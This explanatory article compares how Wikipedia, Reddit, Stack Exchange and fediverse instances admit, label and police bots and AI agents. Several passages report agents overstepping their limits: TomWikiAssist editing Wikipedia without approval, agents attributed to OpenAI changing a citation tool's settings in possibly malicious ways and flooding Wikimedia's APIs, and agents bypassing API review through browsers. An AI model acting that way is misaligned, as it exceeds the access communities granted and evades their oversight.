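# How online communities govern automated agents among their members

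## What bots are and how the four communities are run

A bot is an account or program that acts in an online community without a person deciding each action. Bots repair links, remove spam, deliver reminders and answer commands on Wikipedia, Reddit, the question-and-answer sites of the Stack Exchange network, and the fediverse, a web of independently run social media servers that exchange posts with one another. Wikipedia has had them since 2002. Over the years, volunteers and companies have set rules for who may run a bot, how it must identify itself, how much it may do and who can stop it. In 2026, some programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to take part without permission, which tested those rules in a new way.

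### Bots, semi-automated tools and AI agents

The English-language Wikipedia's bot policy (in its May 2024 text) distinguishes bots from semi-automated or "assisted" editing by whether a person decides on each edit. A bot is assumed to need no further human decisions once someone has launched it. In assisted editing, software helps to find the work and may propose a change, but a person decides whether to make it. Jeffrey Nickerson, who studies Wikipedia's bots, told Digital Trends that a bot can be a simple algorithm or a complex machine-learning system. In his view, all bots have a degree of autonomy, since someone gives them a task and they may then make thousands or even millions of edits on their own.

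An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that chooses its own steps toward a goal and can act on websites. It is also a bot in the broad sense if nobody approves its individual actions, though an unusual one.

Suppose a Wikipedia article cites a newspaper page that no longer loads. A conventional bot follows a rule written in advance by its operator, the person or organisation running it. It requests each link and, if the server returns an error several times, looks for a copy in a web archive and inserts that address. It treats every article the same way, and it does nothing about a link that loads but now leads to an unrelated page, because the rule does not cover that. An editor with a script gets a list of dead links and suggested replacements, opens each archived copy, checks that it supports the sentence, and saves or skips the change. An AI agent may be told only to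 improve articles about bridges. It might replace the dead link, pick a different source, rewrite the sentence, or skip the link and start on another article, and its operator does not know in advance which.

The community can inspect a conventional bot's rule before the bot runs, and it can hold an editor responsible for each saved change. With an agent, it can inspect only a loose instruction and the results. Gizmodo reported on a 2026 case involving an agent called TomWikiAssist. According to the agent's blog, it was told to edit Wikipedia but chose the articles itself and made its changes without human approval.

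*The Roles Bots Play in Wikipedia* (Zheng, Albano and colleagues, 2019) called the bots of its day "human delegates" because a bot's purposes were those of its designer. Much of Wikipedia's system rests on that assumption, under which approving a bot's task means approving what its designer wants done.

Communities also draw the line between bots and semi-automated tools in different places. German Wikipedia does not let programs such as ClueBot NG, which detects vandalism on the English edition, delete people's contributions on their own. According to reframe[Tech], its editors instead use Huggle, a semi-automated tool that draws on the same data. On English Wikipedia, very fast or high-volume assisted editing may count as bot editing, and the volunteer Bot Approvals Group settles doubtful cases.

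Few other sites define their terms this precisely. *Not all who are bots are evil* (Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues, 2022) compared the policies and developer documents of nine platforms in 2020 and 2021 and found formal definitions on only a few. The wording used by Stack Overflow, the largest Stack Exchange site, covered any code or program that connects to its API, the interface through which programs read from and write to a site. A program that uses the ordinary web pages through a browser, as an AI agent can, falls outside that wording.

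### Who makes and enforces the rules

Wikipedia's volunteers write its rules by discussing proposals on public pages and adopting those that win broad agreement. Each language edition has its own set. The Wikimedia Foundation, an American nonprofit, hosts the site and leaves most editorial rules to the volunteers. It also operates servers where they can host their bots, as reframe[Tech] notes. Administrators, experienced editors selected by each edition, enforce the rules and can block accounts. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) count about 1,250 administrators on the English edition, 200 on the German and 150 on the French. An elected Arbitration Committee handles disputes that nobody else can settle. The Bot Approvals Group must approve each task before a bot starts on it, and bot operators must obey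 system administrators on matters of server load.

Reddit belongs to a company, which writes the sitewide rules, controls the API and can close any community. Each topical community, called a subreddit, has unpaid moderators who add local rules, remove posts and ban users. Whoever starts a subreddit becomes its first moderator and picks the others, so ordinary members have little formal say. Moderators can ban a bot from their own subreddit, but only the company can remove it from the whole site. Moderators can also put pressure on the company. In July 2015, moderators of more than 2,000 subreddits went on strike and forced it to meet their demands. *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* (Matias, 2016) examined the strike through interviews and data on over 52,000 subreddits.

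Stack Exchange also has a company that runs the software and sets policy for the whole network. Day-to-day control works through reputation. Users earn points when others vote for their questions and answers, and they gain powers as their points increase, such as editing other people's posts or voting to close a question. Each established site elects moderators to handle problems that voting cannot solve. These general rules also restrain bots, because a new automated account starts with as little reputation as any other newcomer and can do little until people vote for its posts.

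The fediverse has no owner or central authority. Its servers, called instances, run compatible software, of which Mastodon is the best known, and exchange posts through a shared protocol. Each instance's administrator decides who may join, what members may post and whether to allow bots, but has no authority over other instances. If another instance is badly run, an administrator can only block individual accounts or defederate, which cuts off all contact with that instance. Jenn Turner reported on the blog of the coding platform Glitch that a developer can build a bot that is its own server and joins the fediverse directly. The operator is such a bot's only administrator, so everyone else can only block it or cut off contact with its server.

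### What bots have done

Wikipedia's first bot, Rambot, appeared in October 2002 and turned census data into short articles about American towns. Tetteroo (2024) writes in *Autonomous Agents and Cultures of Participation* that it increased the number of articles by more than 60% almost overnight, and that editors argued about it. Later bots mostly did maintenance. R. Stuart Geiger wrote in *Critical Point of View* (Institute of Network Cultures, 2011) that by 2011, 17 of the 20 most prolific editors on English Wikipedia were bots. Bots made about 16% of all edits there, compared with about 10% on the Japanese edition and 30% on the French. Bots also made about half of the edits on the page where editors report vandals for blocking.

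Early typologies of these bots grouped small samples by hand; one project coded 353 Wikipedia bots into 18 kinds of activity and then six clusters. Tsvetkova and colleagues, in *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), sorted internet bots in general by type of action and by benevolent or malevolent intention, as co-author Taha Yasseri explained to the Oxford Internet Institute. Zheng and colleagues classified bots by function. They read the user pages and approval requests of 200 bots, extracted 25 functions, and grouped those that tended to occur in the same bots. This produced nine roles. They then used machine learning to assign the roles to all 1,601 bots registered on English Wikipedia in February 2019.

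| Role | Typical work | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generator | creates articles and redirect pages | Rambot |
| Fixer | repairs links, typos, files and categories | Xqbot |
| Connector | links articles to other wikis and databases | KasparBot |
| Tagger | adds maintenance notices and categories | AnomieBOT |
| Clerk | updates statistics and status pages | WP 1.0 bot |
| Archiver | files away closed discussions | Lowercase sigmabot III |
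| Protector | detects vandalism, spam and rule-breaking | ClueBot NG |
| Advisor | suggests articles, greets newcomers | SuggestBot |
| Notifier | delivers messages and newsletters | NoomBot |

Fixers were the most common and made the most edits. A bot can hold several roles at once: AnomieBOT had 69 separate tasks.

Researchers disagree about how often these bots conflict. *Even Good Bots Fight* counted how often one bot undid another's edit and took the totals as a sign of serious problems in how Wikipedia regulates bots. Geiger and Halfaker repeated the analysis, looked at the edits in context and found that the great majority were routine maintenance. They cite Addbot, which undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days of March 2013. These were links between the language versions of an article, which a central database, Wikidata, had made redundant. The communities concerned had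 approved the clean-up beforehand. The original study's data end in 2010, but its method would have counted all of these edits as conflict. Geiger and Halfaker have the stronger argument, because a raw count of reversals does not distinguish conflicts from planned replacements.

Chad Birch, known on Reddit as Deimorz, wrote AutoModerator, the site's most important bot, to help him moderate r/gaming. In The Daily Dot's *Reddit moderator bots arrive to protect and serve* (2012), he explained that in an active subreddit, a post held by the spam filter for more than about 20 minutes has almost no chance of an audience, and no human moderator is always there to release it. AutoModerator could do so at any time. By the end of January 2012, shortly after its release, more than 54 subreddits used it. Moderators configure its rules for their own subreddit, for example to remove any post containing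 a listed word. According to MIT Technology Review, Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015, and the streaming and chat platforms Twitch and Discord followed with similar tools. The magazine also doubted that it saves moderators much time. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues, who served as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others, nonetheless describe a heavy reliance on it in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019).

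Stack Exchange's counterpart is SmokeDetector, a volunteer-run bot that scans new posts for spam and alerts people who can flag it. Turner recorded that Mastodon drew many hobby bots away from Twitter because Mastodon's API was free and had fewer restrictions.

### A census of Reddit's bots

*Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest picture of one community's bots. Redditors often reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to automated comments, and two public ranking projects collected those replies as votes. Sun and colleagues retrieved the posting histories of all 3,389 accounts with at least ten votes from an archive. The oldest account dates from December 2005, six months after Reddit opened.

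The researchers first described each bot by 33 measurements, such as how evenly it posted around the clock, how many subreddits it used, whether users had to summon it, and what it wrote about. They kept the 23 most informative. They then used hierarchical clustering, which merges the most similar bots into groups and those groups into larger ones, and stopped at 18 types, which they found easiest to interpret. The average silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer each bot is to its own group than to the nearest other one, was 0.245. This low score means the borders between types are blurry, although a second clustering method gave broadly similar groups.

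Some of the types focus on a subject, such as gaming, politics, or technology and programming. Others are distinguished by behaviour, such as posting in few subreddits or waiting for a user's command. Four types do governance, moderation or utility work. The conversational type includes early language-model accounts. Around the turn of 2021, bots built on GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, talked to one another in dedicated subreddits.

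The number of active bots peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began to fall at the start of 2022, more than a year before Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge for API access. Many people nevertheless blame the fall on this decision. The charges, introduced in July 2023, did reduce bots' submissions, which immediately dropped to nearly zero and only partly recovered. The mix of bot types hardly changed, and no type disappeared.

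These figures leave out AutoModerator, and the decline in bots' comments disappears when it is included. AutoModerator has posted more than 600 million comments since July 2015 and is now about ten times as active as all the other bots in the census combined. Automation on Reddit has moved from many independent operators toward a single tool that the company maintains and moderators configure.

The census is strongly biased toward long-lived, well-behaved bots, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. A covert spam account may disappear before it collects ten votes, and a bot that never posts in public collects none. The better an account passes for human, the less likely people are to call it a bot, so the spread of language models could itself lower the count. The early growth is also somewhat doubtful, since the surviving ranking projects date from 2018 and 2020, and bots that had already gone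 silent were less likely to receive votes. The decline is therefore good evidence about bots that people recognise, but very little evidence about undeclared automation, meaning automated activity from accounts that present themselves as ordinary members.

### Why Wikipedia holds bots to a higher standard

Wikipedia's bot policy applies every ordinary rule to bots and adds more, partly because bots can edit far faster than people. Addbot, for example, averaged about five removals a minute, day and night, in March 2013. Speed is a weaker reason for extra rules on AI agents. Editors quoted in *TomWikiAssist*, a post on the blog The Wikipedian about the agent of that name, pointed out that an agent can keep to a human pace and volume.

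Each bot edit also gets less scrutiny than a human edit. The operator does not check each page, and other editors seldom do, because Wikipedia's list of recent changes hides the edits of approved bots by default.

Finally, a malfunctioning or misused bot can cause severe disruption. A bot with a faulty rule repeats the error on every page the rule matches until none are left or an administrator blocks it, whereas a careless editor spoils only a few pages before somebody objects.

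## How an automated account is admitted

English Wikipedia applies its higher standard for bots mostly before they start work. Any bot that makes logged actions, such as editing pages, uploading files or creating accounts, needs approval for each task. Wikipedia's bot policy quotes Headbomb, a member of the Bot Approvals Group, who compares approval to a driving licence. People who drive without one can get into trouble even if they drive well, and people who have one still may not speed. Reddit, Stack Exchange and most fediverse instances require less and tend to check something other than the bot's task.

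### Filing a request on English Wikipedia

The operator first creates a separate account for the bot, with a name that shows it is automated and a user page that identifies the operator. Someone who normally edits without an account has to register before running a bot. The operator then files a request on a public page and must state precisely what the bot will do and link to discussions where other editors agreed to the task. The operator must also explain whether a person assists the bot, whether it runs continuously or at intervals, and how fast it edits.

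To win approval, the operator should demonstrate that the bot is harmless and useful, does not waste server resources, follows the site's other policies and writes informative edit summaries. The bot may perform only tasks for which there is consensus, Wikipedia's word for broad agreement among editors. Many applicants struggle to meet this requirement because programming skill does not help with it. According to the policy, agreement among a few people on a little-read talk page has often led to controversy once more editors heard of it, so operators are encouraged to announce their plans on the noticeboards of the areas the bot would affect.

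Reviewers consider the operator as well as the bot. Applicants should be editors in good standing with experience of the kind of work they want to automate. Wikipedia has an advice page, *Not ready to be a bot operator*, for people whose requests were closed quickly. It explains that reviewers judge whether the applicant is currently suited to running a bot, not the applicant's character or programming. It suggests more ordinary editing and practice with bots that need no approval, and adds that many respected operators had requests denied before they had others approved. An AI agent with a new account has no editing record, so any case for approving it would rest on its operator's record.

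The archived request *Bots/Requests for approval/EranBot 3* (2018) shows the kind of detail that reviewers receive. EranBot's operator filed it on 15 September 2018, describing the bot as automatic and written in Python, and linking to its source code on GitHub. The bot sent newly added text to iThenticate, a commercial service that compares writing with existing sources. Edits with more than 50% similarity counted as suspected copyright violations, which editors could check by hand in a tool called CopyPatrol. The operator named three of the most active checkers. The request was approved.

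Reviewers could judge most of this without reading the code. They knew what text the bot examined, what threshold triggered a report, and that a person would look at each suspected copy before anything happened to it. A false alarm would take some of an editor's time but would not remove anybody's writing. The operator of an AI agent told only to improve articles about bridges could not give reviewers this information.

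### Comment, trial and decision

Anyone may comment on an open request. In 2022 an editor who felt too inexperienced to join Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group asked on its talk page whether it had a role for assistants. Another user, Headbomb, suggested getting involved with requests and commenting on any potential problems.

Other editors choose the group's members in a public discussion. A candidate opens a nomination page and must announce it in four places, including the administrators' noticeboard and the bot noticeboard. After about a week, a bureaucrat closes the discussion. Bureaucrats are the few editors the community trusts to grant special account rights, including the bot flag.

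A member of the group typically approves a short trial and sets its length and terms. The operator supervises the bot during the trial, reviews its edits and repairs any mistakes. The bot must run slowly enough for other people to check its work. If problems arise, the group can extend the trial until the community is confident that the bot will work correctly.

ClueBot NG, the anti-vandalism bot, went through a second trial in November 2010. People affected by it left comments on the page *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010). One asked what the bot meant by "possible vandalism". Crispy1989 replied for the bot that it had wrongly identified the edit, probably because it did not recognise HTML colour codes, and that a more complete parser (the component that interprets a page's markup) would fix this. Someone else found the bot's warning harsh, had not realised they could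 undo its action, and wondered whether trying to edit again would make the bot treat them more and more as a vandal. A programmer testing alone might have found the colour-code error, but the problem with the warning came to light because the bot had sent it to real people.

ClueBot NG is also a useful precedent because it learned to recognise vandalism from edits that people had already classified, not from rules written out in advance. Wikipedia's bot policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that call for human judgement, but it allows exceptions. One example it gives is vandalism removal where the community has accepted the rate of false positives (good edits wrongly undone).

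The group could in principle approve a program built on a language model if it had one narrow task and a measurable error rate. An agent that picks its own tasks is much harder to assess. Fifty good citation edits in a trial are weak evidence of how it will behave when it decides to rewrite a biography or when another editor argues with it.

After the trial and discussion, the group approves or declines the task. Operators can also withdraw a request, and the group can mark an abandoned one as expired. If the group approves, a bureaucrat gives the account the bot flag, which marks it as an approved bot and relaxes some technical limits. Closed requests stay in a public archive, so later editors can compare a bot's work with the task the group approved.

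A single request can occupy volunteers on and off for over a year. The list of open requests on *Bots/Requests for approval* in late April 2024 included DoggoBot 10, still in trial almost 14 months after its operator filed the request. AussieBot 1 had been open for 13 months and was in an extended trial, with a note that its operator needed to respond. PrimeBOT 39 had been open for more than 11 months and was on hold. These cases do not show how long requests usually take, and AussieBot's delay, at least, depended partly on its operator.

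### Speedy approval

The group can approve a request without a trial if the task is technically simple and uncontroversial, or duplicates an existing task. Trusted operators benefit most from this. The group can also quickly decline controversial tasks and those it commonly refuses, especially when the applicant is new.

The shortcut saves work, but a technically simple task can still disturb many people. MalnadachBot received a speedy approval, and one member of the group later widened its scope. The bot corrected outdated HTML, much of it in the decorative signatures that editors leave on discussion pages. An editor objected in a thread archived in *Village pump (policy)/Archive 179*, part of Wikipedia's main forum for policy discussion. The editor said the bot was working through nearly every discussion from the site's more than 20 years, including many pages that nobody had edited for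 over ten. The editor added that it had made millions of edits, with many millions more to come, and that over 12 months many users had complained that it was clogging their watchlists, which show changes to the pages they follow.

The editor's main complaint was that the benefit did not justify the disturbance. If more people had discussed the bot before it was approved, someone might have raised this objection when it had made only a handful of edits. A trial alone might not have revealed the problem, because a few dozen corrected signatures are too few to bother anyone.

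Speedy approval can also miss side effects on other sites. In April 2024 an editor warned on the group's talk page that a bot with no account on the central database Wikidata can cut an article's links to its counterparts in other languages when it moves the article to a new title. Reviewers looking only at English Wikipedia would see a correctly renamed article. The editor cited one discussion of a speedily approved page-moving bot and another about some 5,000 television-season articles that had lost their links after moves.

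### What may run without approval

Operators may, without approval, test a bot by making very few edits on test pages such as the sandbox, or run one that edits only their own user pages and causes no disruption. A program that only reads Wikipedia also needs no approval from the group, because the requirement applies to logged actions. However, the policy forbids bots from downloading large parts of the site page by page and directs operators to ready-made copies of the database instead.

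These exemptions cover much of what AI agents have done. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that agents had edited its wikis without anyone seeking approval for them, and that it believed OpenAI had operated them. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation's finding that almost all of the edits were tests in sandbox areas. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation thought these were potentially malicious attempts to use the tool to fetch data from other services. The agents also sent millions of requests to Wikimedia's APIs.

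Under English Wikipedia's policy, an operator could have made a small number of those sandbox edits without asking anyone. The Bot Approvals Group would not have reviewed the API requests, the heaviest part of the activity, unless they led to a logged action. An operator who followed the approval rules could therefore still run an agent that strained the servers, although other rules would apply.

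An operator may fix or improve an approved task without another request, but larger changes need some discussion, and a completely new task usually needs a new approval. The operator of a conventional bot knows when the program has changed, but the developer of an AI agent's underlying model may replace that model with a newer version while the operator's code and instructions stay the same. The agent may then behave differently on the same task. The May 2024 policy does not cover this, and an approval for an agent would probably have to name the model and require a new trial when the model changes.

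### Human editors who work like bots

Wikipedia also expects human editors to file a request if they are unsure whether their semi-automated work counts as bot editing. Large-scale page creation needs approval even if a person is partly involved. The community never set an exact threshold for "large-scale", though nobody opposed a suggestion of more than 25 or 50 pages.

Hardly anyone seems to have used this route. In July 2023 an editor, Paradise Chronicle, asked on the group's talk page whether anybody had ever applied under these rules, then searched the archive and found no requests. Headbomb could not remember a successful one, but recalled that many people had asked at the bot noticeboard how to proceed, and that others had always asked them whether they had consensus. Administrators had also blocked editors for breaking the rule.

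Some editors argued in early 2026 that the rule on bot-like editing already covers AI agents, according to The Wikipedian. They may be right about the wording, but in practice the rule has given administrators a reason to block people and has led to almost no applications. Operators of AI agents have even less reason to apply if their agents work slowly enough to look like ordinary editors.

In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors tightened the rules on content but did not create a separate way to admit agents. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reported that the new guideline bars text generated by language models from new and existing articles, except for suggested refinements to an editor's own writing. An agent's operator can therefore no longer usefully seek approval for writing article text. In its October statement, the Foundation still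 described the older arrangement, in which Wikipedia allows bots that operators disclose and the community approves.

### Bots with administrator rights

Wikipedia has a stricter process for bots with administrator rights (adminbots) because they can do much more damage. The operator must already be an administrator. Before filing the request, the operator must ask the community in a prominent place, such as the administrators' noticeboard, whether it wants a bot to do the work. If there is no evidence that the bot is needed or wanted, the group reviewing the request puts it on hold or denies it.

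The group then examines the program. Operators of ordinary bots may keep their source code private, although the policy encourages them to publish it. An adminbot's operator may also keep it private, but must show it to any administrator or member of the group who asks during the review. The operator can demonstrate the bot in a dry run without administrator rights, or run it from their own account with its edits clearly marked. After the group is satisfied, the bureaucrat who handles the request for rights checks that enough people knew about the discussion and supported the bot.

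Operators must watch adminbots closely during development and trials, including after each code update, and shut them down at the first sign of incorrect behaviour. Much of this would suit AI agents. A dry run would be especially useful, because reviewers could read a list of the actions an agent would have taken before it had the power to take them. Reading the code would help less than it does with a conventional adminbot, because the operator's program may be a short set of instructions and a connection to a commercial model, and nobody can tell from those what the model will decide.

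### Registration and review on Reddit

For many years an operator could register an app to use Reddit's API without review. The operator filled in a short form, received an identifier and a secret key, and used them to run a bot from an ordinary Reddit account. Moderators often learned of a bot only when it posted in their subreddit.

Since late 2025, Reddit's Responsible Builder Policy has required people who want to use the API to explain their intended use and wait for the company's permission. Wikipedia also requires applicants to describe a purpose, but Reddit reviews requests privately, so members cannot question the applicant on a public page. Subreddits can still refuse a bot the company has approved.

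Reddit also offers the Developer Platform, which runs apps on Reddit's servers. Reddit reviews an app before its general release, and moderators then choose whether to install it in their subreddits. In the older sequence, a bot arrived first and moderators reacted afterwards. Moderators also have a choice that Wikipedia's editors do not, because an app can be installed in one subreddit and left out of another whose members dislike it.

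Operators can bypass both routes, because an AI agent that works through a web browser needs neither an API key nor installation by a moderator. Tighter API review could make browser use more attractive to operators who expect a refusal, though it still stops those who want the speed and reliability of the API.

### Keys and accounts on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange checks even less before a bot starts. An operator registers the program on Stack Apps, the network's site for software that uses its API, and receives a key, which mainly raises the number of requests the program can make each day. To write to the site, the program also needs a user to authorise it to act through their account, so its contributions belong to an account with its own reputation and history.

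Stack Exchange's rules prohibit mass or automated registration of accounts without the company's written approval. This rule does not require any review of what a manually created account will post. The network appears to have no public procedure for proposing a posting bot's task, testing it and getting a decision. Operators can describe a tool on Stack Apps or ask for opinions on Meta, where members discuss how the sites work, but neither counts as approval.

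The spam detector SmokeDetector earned trust by being useful to people who already had standing on the site, and some users have let it cast spam flags through their accounts. An AI agent could earn trust in a similar way by working as an assistant, but this would be slow for an agent that wants to post answers under its own name.

### Permission on fediverse instances

Fediverse administrators admit bots in different ways. The instance datasci.social asks operators to get permission for a bot when they sign up. Hachyderm, an instance popular with people who work in technology, uses verification so that administrators know who is behind an account. On tucson.social, a forum for the city of Tucson, a community's moderators must opt in before a bot may work there.

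These instances check different things. Requiring permission at signup lets an administrator ask what the bot is for before it posts. Verification establishes who runs the bot, which helps when something goes wrong but does not show that the bot is well made or welcome. Requiring moderators to opt in, much as Reddit's Developer Platform lets subreddits choose, protects people who never agreed to the administrator's decision.

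Some administrators have set up instances for bots. The best known, botsin.space, gave hobbyists a place where automated posts were normal and nobody had to argue for an exception. It stopped accepting new posts in December 2024, after the cost and work of running it became too much for its administrator. A bot that runs as its own server, like those Turner described, does not go through admission.

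Libera.Chat, a volunteer-run network of text chat channels outside these four communities, similarly requires bots, including AI agents, to have permission from the people who run a channel before joining it. Yet Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that people kept deploying agents built with OpenClaw and Hermes, two software packages for running AI agents, although a combination of policies forbade them. Ignorance of the rules partly explained this, but several people running agents had also sent emails suggesting that they thought the policy did not affect their software. Attendees considered whether to make the policy more explicit.

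### What an operator gains by asking

| Route | Who decides | What they examine | Work for volunteers | What the operator gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia bot request | Bot Approvals Group, after public comment | Task, consensus, trial edits and operator's experience; also code for adminbots | Heavy, sometimes for over a year | Bot flag, looser technical limits and permission for the task |
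| Reddit API | The company | Intended use | Little before the bot posts; moderators deal with it afterwards | API access |
| Reddit Developer Platform | The company, then each subreddit's moderators | The app and its use in a subreddit | A decision in each subreddit | Hosting and access to subreddits that want the app |
| Stack Exchange API key | No case-by-case reviewer | Very little | Little at the start; members judge posts later | A larger request allowance |
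| Fediverse instance | Administrator, sometimes with local moderators | Purpose, identity or local consent, depending on the instance | Mostly for the administrator | An account on that instance, with no right to reach others |

Wikipedia's process is by far the most demanding, and it works best for operators who need approval. Someone correcting 100,000 links is unlikely to go unnoticed, and any administrator may block an unapproved bot without further discussion. Approval removes that risk as long as the bot keeps to its task. The bot flag also keeps the bot's edits from flooding other editors' lists of recent changes.

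An AI agent that makes ten edits a day gains much less from approval than a high-volume bot does. It doesn't need looser speed limits, and its edits don't flood anyone's watchlist. If its operator applies, volunteers will examine the agent closely and may refuse it, whereas an undeclared agent may pass as a new editor for some time. The process therefore tends to attract careful operators with large, repetitive tasks, while operators of the agents that most need examination have the least reason to apply. A lighter form of approval for small experiments might help, but it would give volunteers more requests to review and would still depend on operators coming forward.

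Communities could also examine what an agent's software allows it to do. Wikipedia's reviewers ask what task a bot will do, which makes sense if the program can do nothing else. Libera.Chat's staff assume that a language model may take any action its surrounding software permits, whatever its operator intended. If Wikipedia made the same assumption, it would approve only agents whose software restricted them to certain pages and kinds of edit. Reviewers could check those restrictions even though nobody could predict an agent's choices within them.

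## How automated accounts are labelled, and what labels change

Ordinary members rarely see a bot's approval or registration. They see it later in a page history or a thread, and whether they can tell it is automated depends on whether its name, a label or a statement on the account discloses this. Some of these disclosures not only inform readers but also change how the site's software treats the bot, which makes it more important who sets them and whether anyone checks them.

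### Names, notices and the bot flag on Wikipedia

A Wikipedia bot account's name should show that its edits are automated. Wikipedia's bot policy suggests basing the name on the bot's task or the operator's username, and operators usually put "Bot" at the end. The bot's user page must also carry a standard notice and repeat the details from the operator's approval request, so the Bot Approvals Group can compare the two.

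Two further rules keep a bot's account name a reliable sign of automation. Operators should not use the bot's account to answer messages about the bot, so that a person's replies do not appear under an automated name. New bots must also use "assertion", a setting that makes the software refuse an edit if the bot is no longer logged in. Otherwise, the bot could keep editing with nothing to link the edits to its account.

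The bot flag affects the software more than it affects readers. Stewards, who manage account rights across many wikis, set the flag until April 2006, when a new extension to the site's software let bureaucrats take over the job (The Signpost, *Technology report*, 2006).

The flag mainly hides the bot's edits from the list of recent changes, but editors can choose to show them, and each then appears with a "b" beside it. According to Wikipedia's *Help:Recent changes*, most but not all bot edits carry this mark, and editors who see a bot edit where it should not appear should tell the operator.

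The flag also comes with permissions, which each wiki running Wikipedia's software can adjust. On the wiki of the software project QEMU, for example, the software automatically marks a bot's edits as patrolled (already checked). A bot's minor edits to a discussion page do not trigger a new-message alert there, and bots can request more data from the API at a time. English Wikipedia's settings may differ. Its bureaucrats can also give a bot a second flag, "copyviobot", which lets it attach information to edits for the feed where editors review new pages.

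Editors have disagreed about how much bot activity the software should hide. In a request on Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers track bugs and proposed features, one user asked for a way to hide bot edits from watchlists as well. A commenter said that bots' edits to articles about years had made his watchlist unusable. Another objected that a watchlist exists to show every change to the pages on it, whoever made it. One proposed compromise was to let each user choose.

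Hiding edits is reasonably safe when the community has already examined the task. If operators could set the flag that hides edits themselves, vandals would have good reason to use it. Hiding an AI agent's edits by default would be a bad idea even after approval, because a trial is a weaker guide to what the agent will do next. Its edits should be easier to find than those made by people. Wikipedia could tag them, as it already does with some edits, such as those that blank a page, because editors can filter recent changes by tag.

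### Reddit's [App] label

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the [App] label on 25 March 2026 in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". His reason, quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, was that as AI spreads, users should know whether they are talking to a person. The label is for accounts that use automation in ways Reddit allows. Reddit removes spam bots and other accounts that break its rules.

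Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two labels for automated accounts on Reddit. Apps that run on Reddit's Developer Platform carry the label "Developer Platform App", and other automated accounts carry "App". Developers can get a label by registering the account, but Reddit can also label accounts it has identified as automated. In the first phase, Reddit notified such accounts and asked developers to register even if they had not received a notice. Those who registered before the end of June could qualify for a bounty for porting their apps.

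On Wikipedia and Mastodon, an automated account looks like any other account until its operator discloses the automation or someone detects it. Reddit can label an account without the operator's disclosure, but only if it detects the automation, and it does not fully publish its detection methods.

Reports differ on where Reddit shows the label. According to Help Net Security, Reddit moved its labels from the content that apps posted to account profiles on 31 March. Social Media Today describes tags in the feed, as part of the username. Few people open the profile of everyone they reply to, so a label shown only there is easier to miss.

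Reddit's label could appear on accounts that mix human and automated activity, although Huffman told users that anyone who sees it is dealing with a machine. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, gives the example of a moderator who uses a script for repetitive work but writes every comment by hand in a browser. This account could still receive the label if it showed signs of automation. Huffman acknowledged in replies to users that such cases are unclear, and Reddit encourages people to keep separate accounts for automation and personal use. If many mixed accounts carry the label, readers will learn to discount it.

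The label also does not cover AI-written text that a person posts, such as a chatbot's answer pasted into a comment. Huffman left the regulation of such text to each subreddit instead of setting a site-wide rule. A bot needs the label even if it only posts a weekly reminder that a person wrote.

### Mastodon's automated setting

On Mastodon, account owners label their own accounts by ticking "This is an automated account" in the profile settings. The box is unticked by default. Ticking it adds a bot icon or the word "Automated" to the profile. According to Mastodon's documentation, the label can mean that the account may act automatically, may have nobody monitoring it, or identifies as a robot. Someone who sees the label therefore knows that a reply may go unread, but not what kind of program is running.

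The bot mark changes almost nothing beyond how an account is displayed. Mastodon describes it as only a visual indication, although other software may treat marked accounts differently. *Mastodon User Profile and Preferences*, Hachyderm's guide for its members, also says that the setting adds the word "bot" and changes nothing else.

The mark also travels between instances. Every account in the fediverse has a type, which its server sends to other servers along with the name and picture. The shared protocol has five types: Person, Application, Service, Group and Organization. The process runs roughly as follows:

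1. The owner of a weather bot ticks the box, and the bot's server changes the account's type from Person to Service.
2. Another instance fetches the bot's profile, for instance because one of its members follows the bot.
3. If that instance runs Mastodon, it reads Service or Application as a bot flag and shows the mark to its own members.

*FEP-2677*, a proposal for a common fediverse standard, notes that Mastodon uses the Service type for bots. GoToSocial, another fediverse server program, does the same for accounts that users have marked as bots, and keeps Application for the account that a server uses to make its own requests. According to Fedify, a toolkit for building fediverse software, the server program Misskey also treats both Service and Application accounts as bots. The convention therefore works across several independently developed programs.

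None of these steps verifies that the label is accurate. The receiving instance relies on the account type that the sending server supplies, and Mastodon treats an account as a person unless that type indicates otherwise. A developer whose bot acts as its own server can send the type "Person".

Individual instances can add checks for their own members. Hachyderm's *Bot and Post Automation* requires owners to tick the box for every bot and verify it with the instance. Almost all bots must also include the hashtag #hachybots in every post so that people can filter out those posts. Administrators sometimes waive the hashtag for bots that benefit the community, provided the account is clearly marked. They can limit or ban bots that break these rules. Bots from other instances carry whatever label their owners chose.

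Hachyderm also had to decide what needs a label. A club secretary who writes an announcement on Monday and schedules it for Friday is using automation, but few people would call the account a bot. Hachyderm decides mostly by whether a person wrote the post and whether it is meant to repeat. An AI agent writes each post afresh and need not repeat itself, so the useful test for agents is whether a person wrote the post.

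### Stack Exchange credits text

Stack Exchange appears to have no general label for automated accounts, but it does have a disclosure rule for AI-generated text. According to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), the company lets each site decide whether to allow AI-generated content, and Stack Overflow bans it. On sites that allow it, the company considers such text "not your own work", and the person posting must reference it as they would other people's writing. The credit appears in the post, and readers and moderators have to notice if it is missing.

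The lack of an account label caused less trouble when bots mostly worked in the background. SOBotics, a group that runs bots to watch Stack Overflow, began in May 2016 with three users who wanted to shorten the queue of questions that members had proposed closing. According to Stack Overflow (2019), their first bot fetched those questions through the API and let people filter them. Someone reading answers on the site would have had little reason to encounter it.

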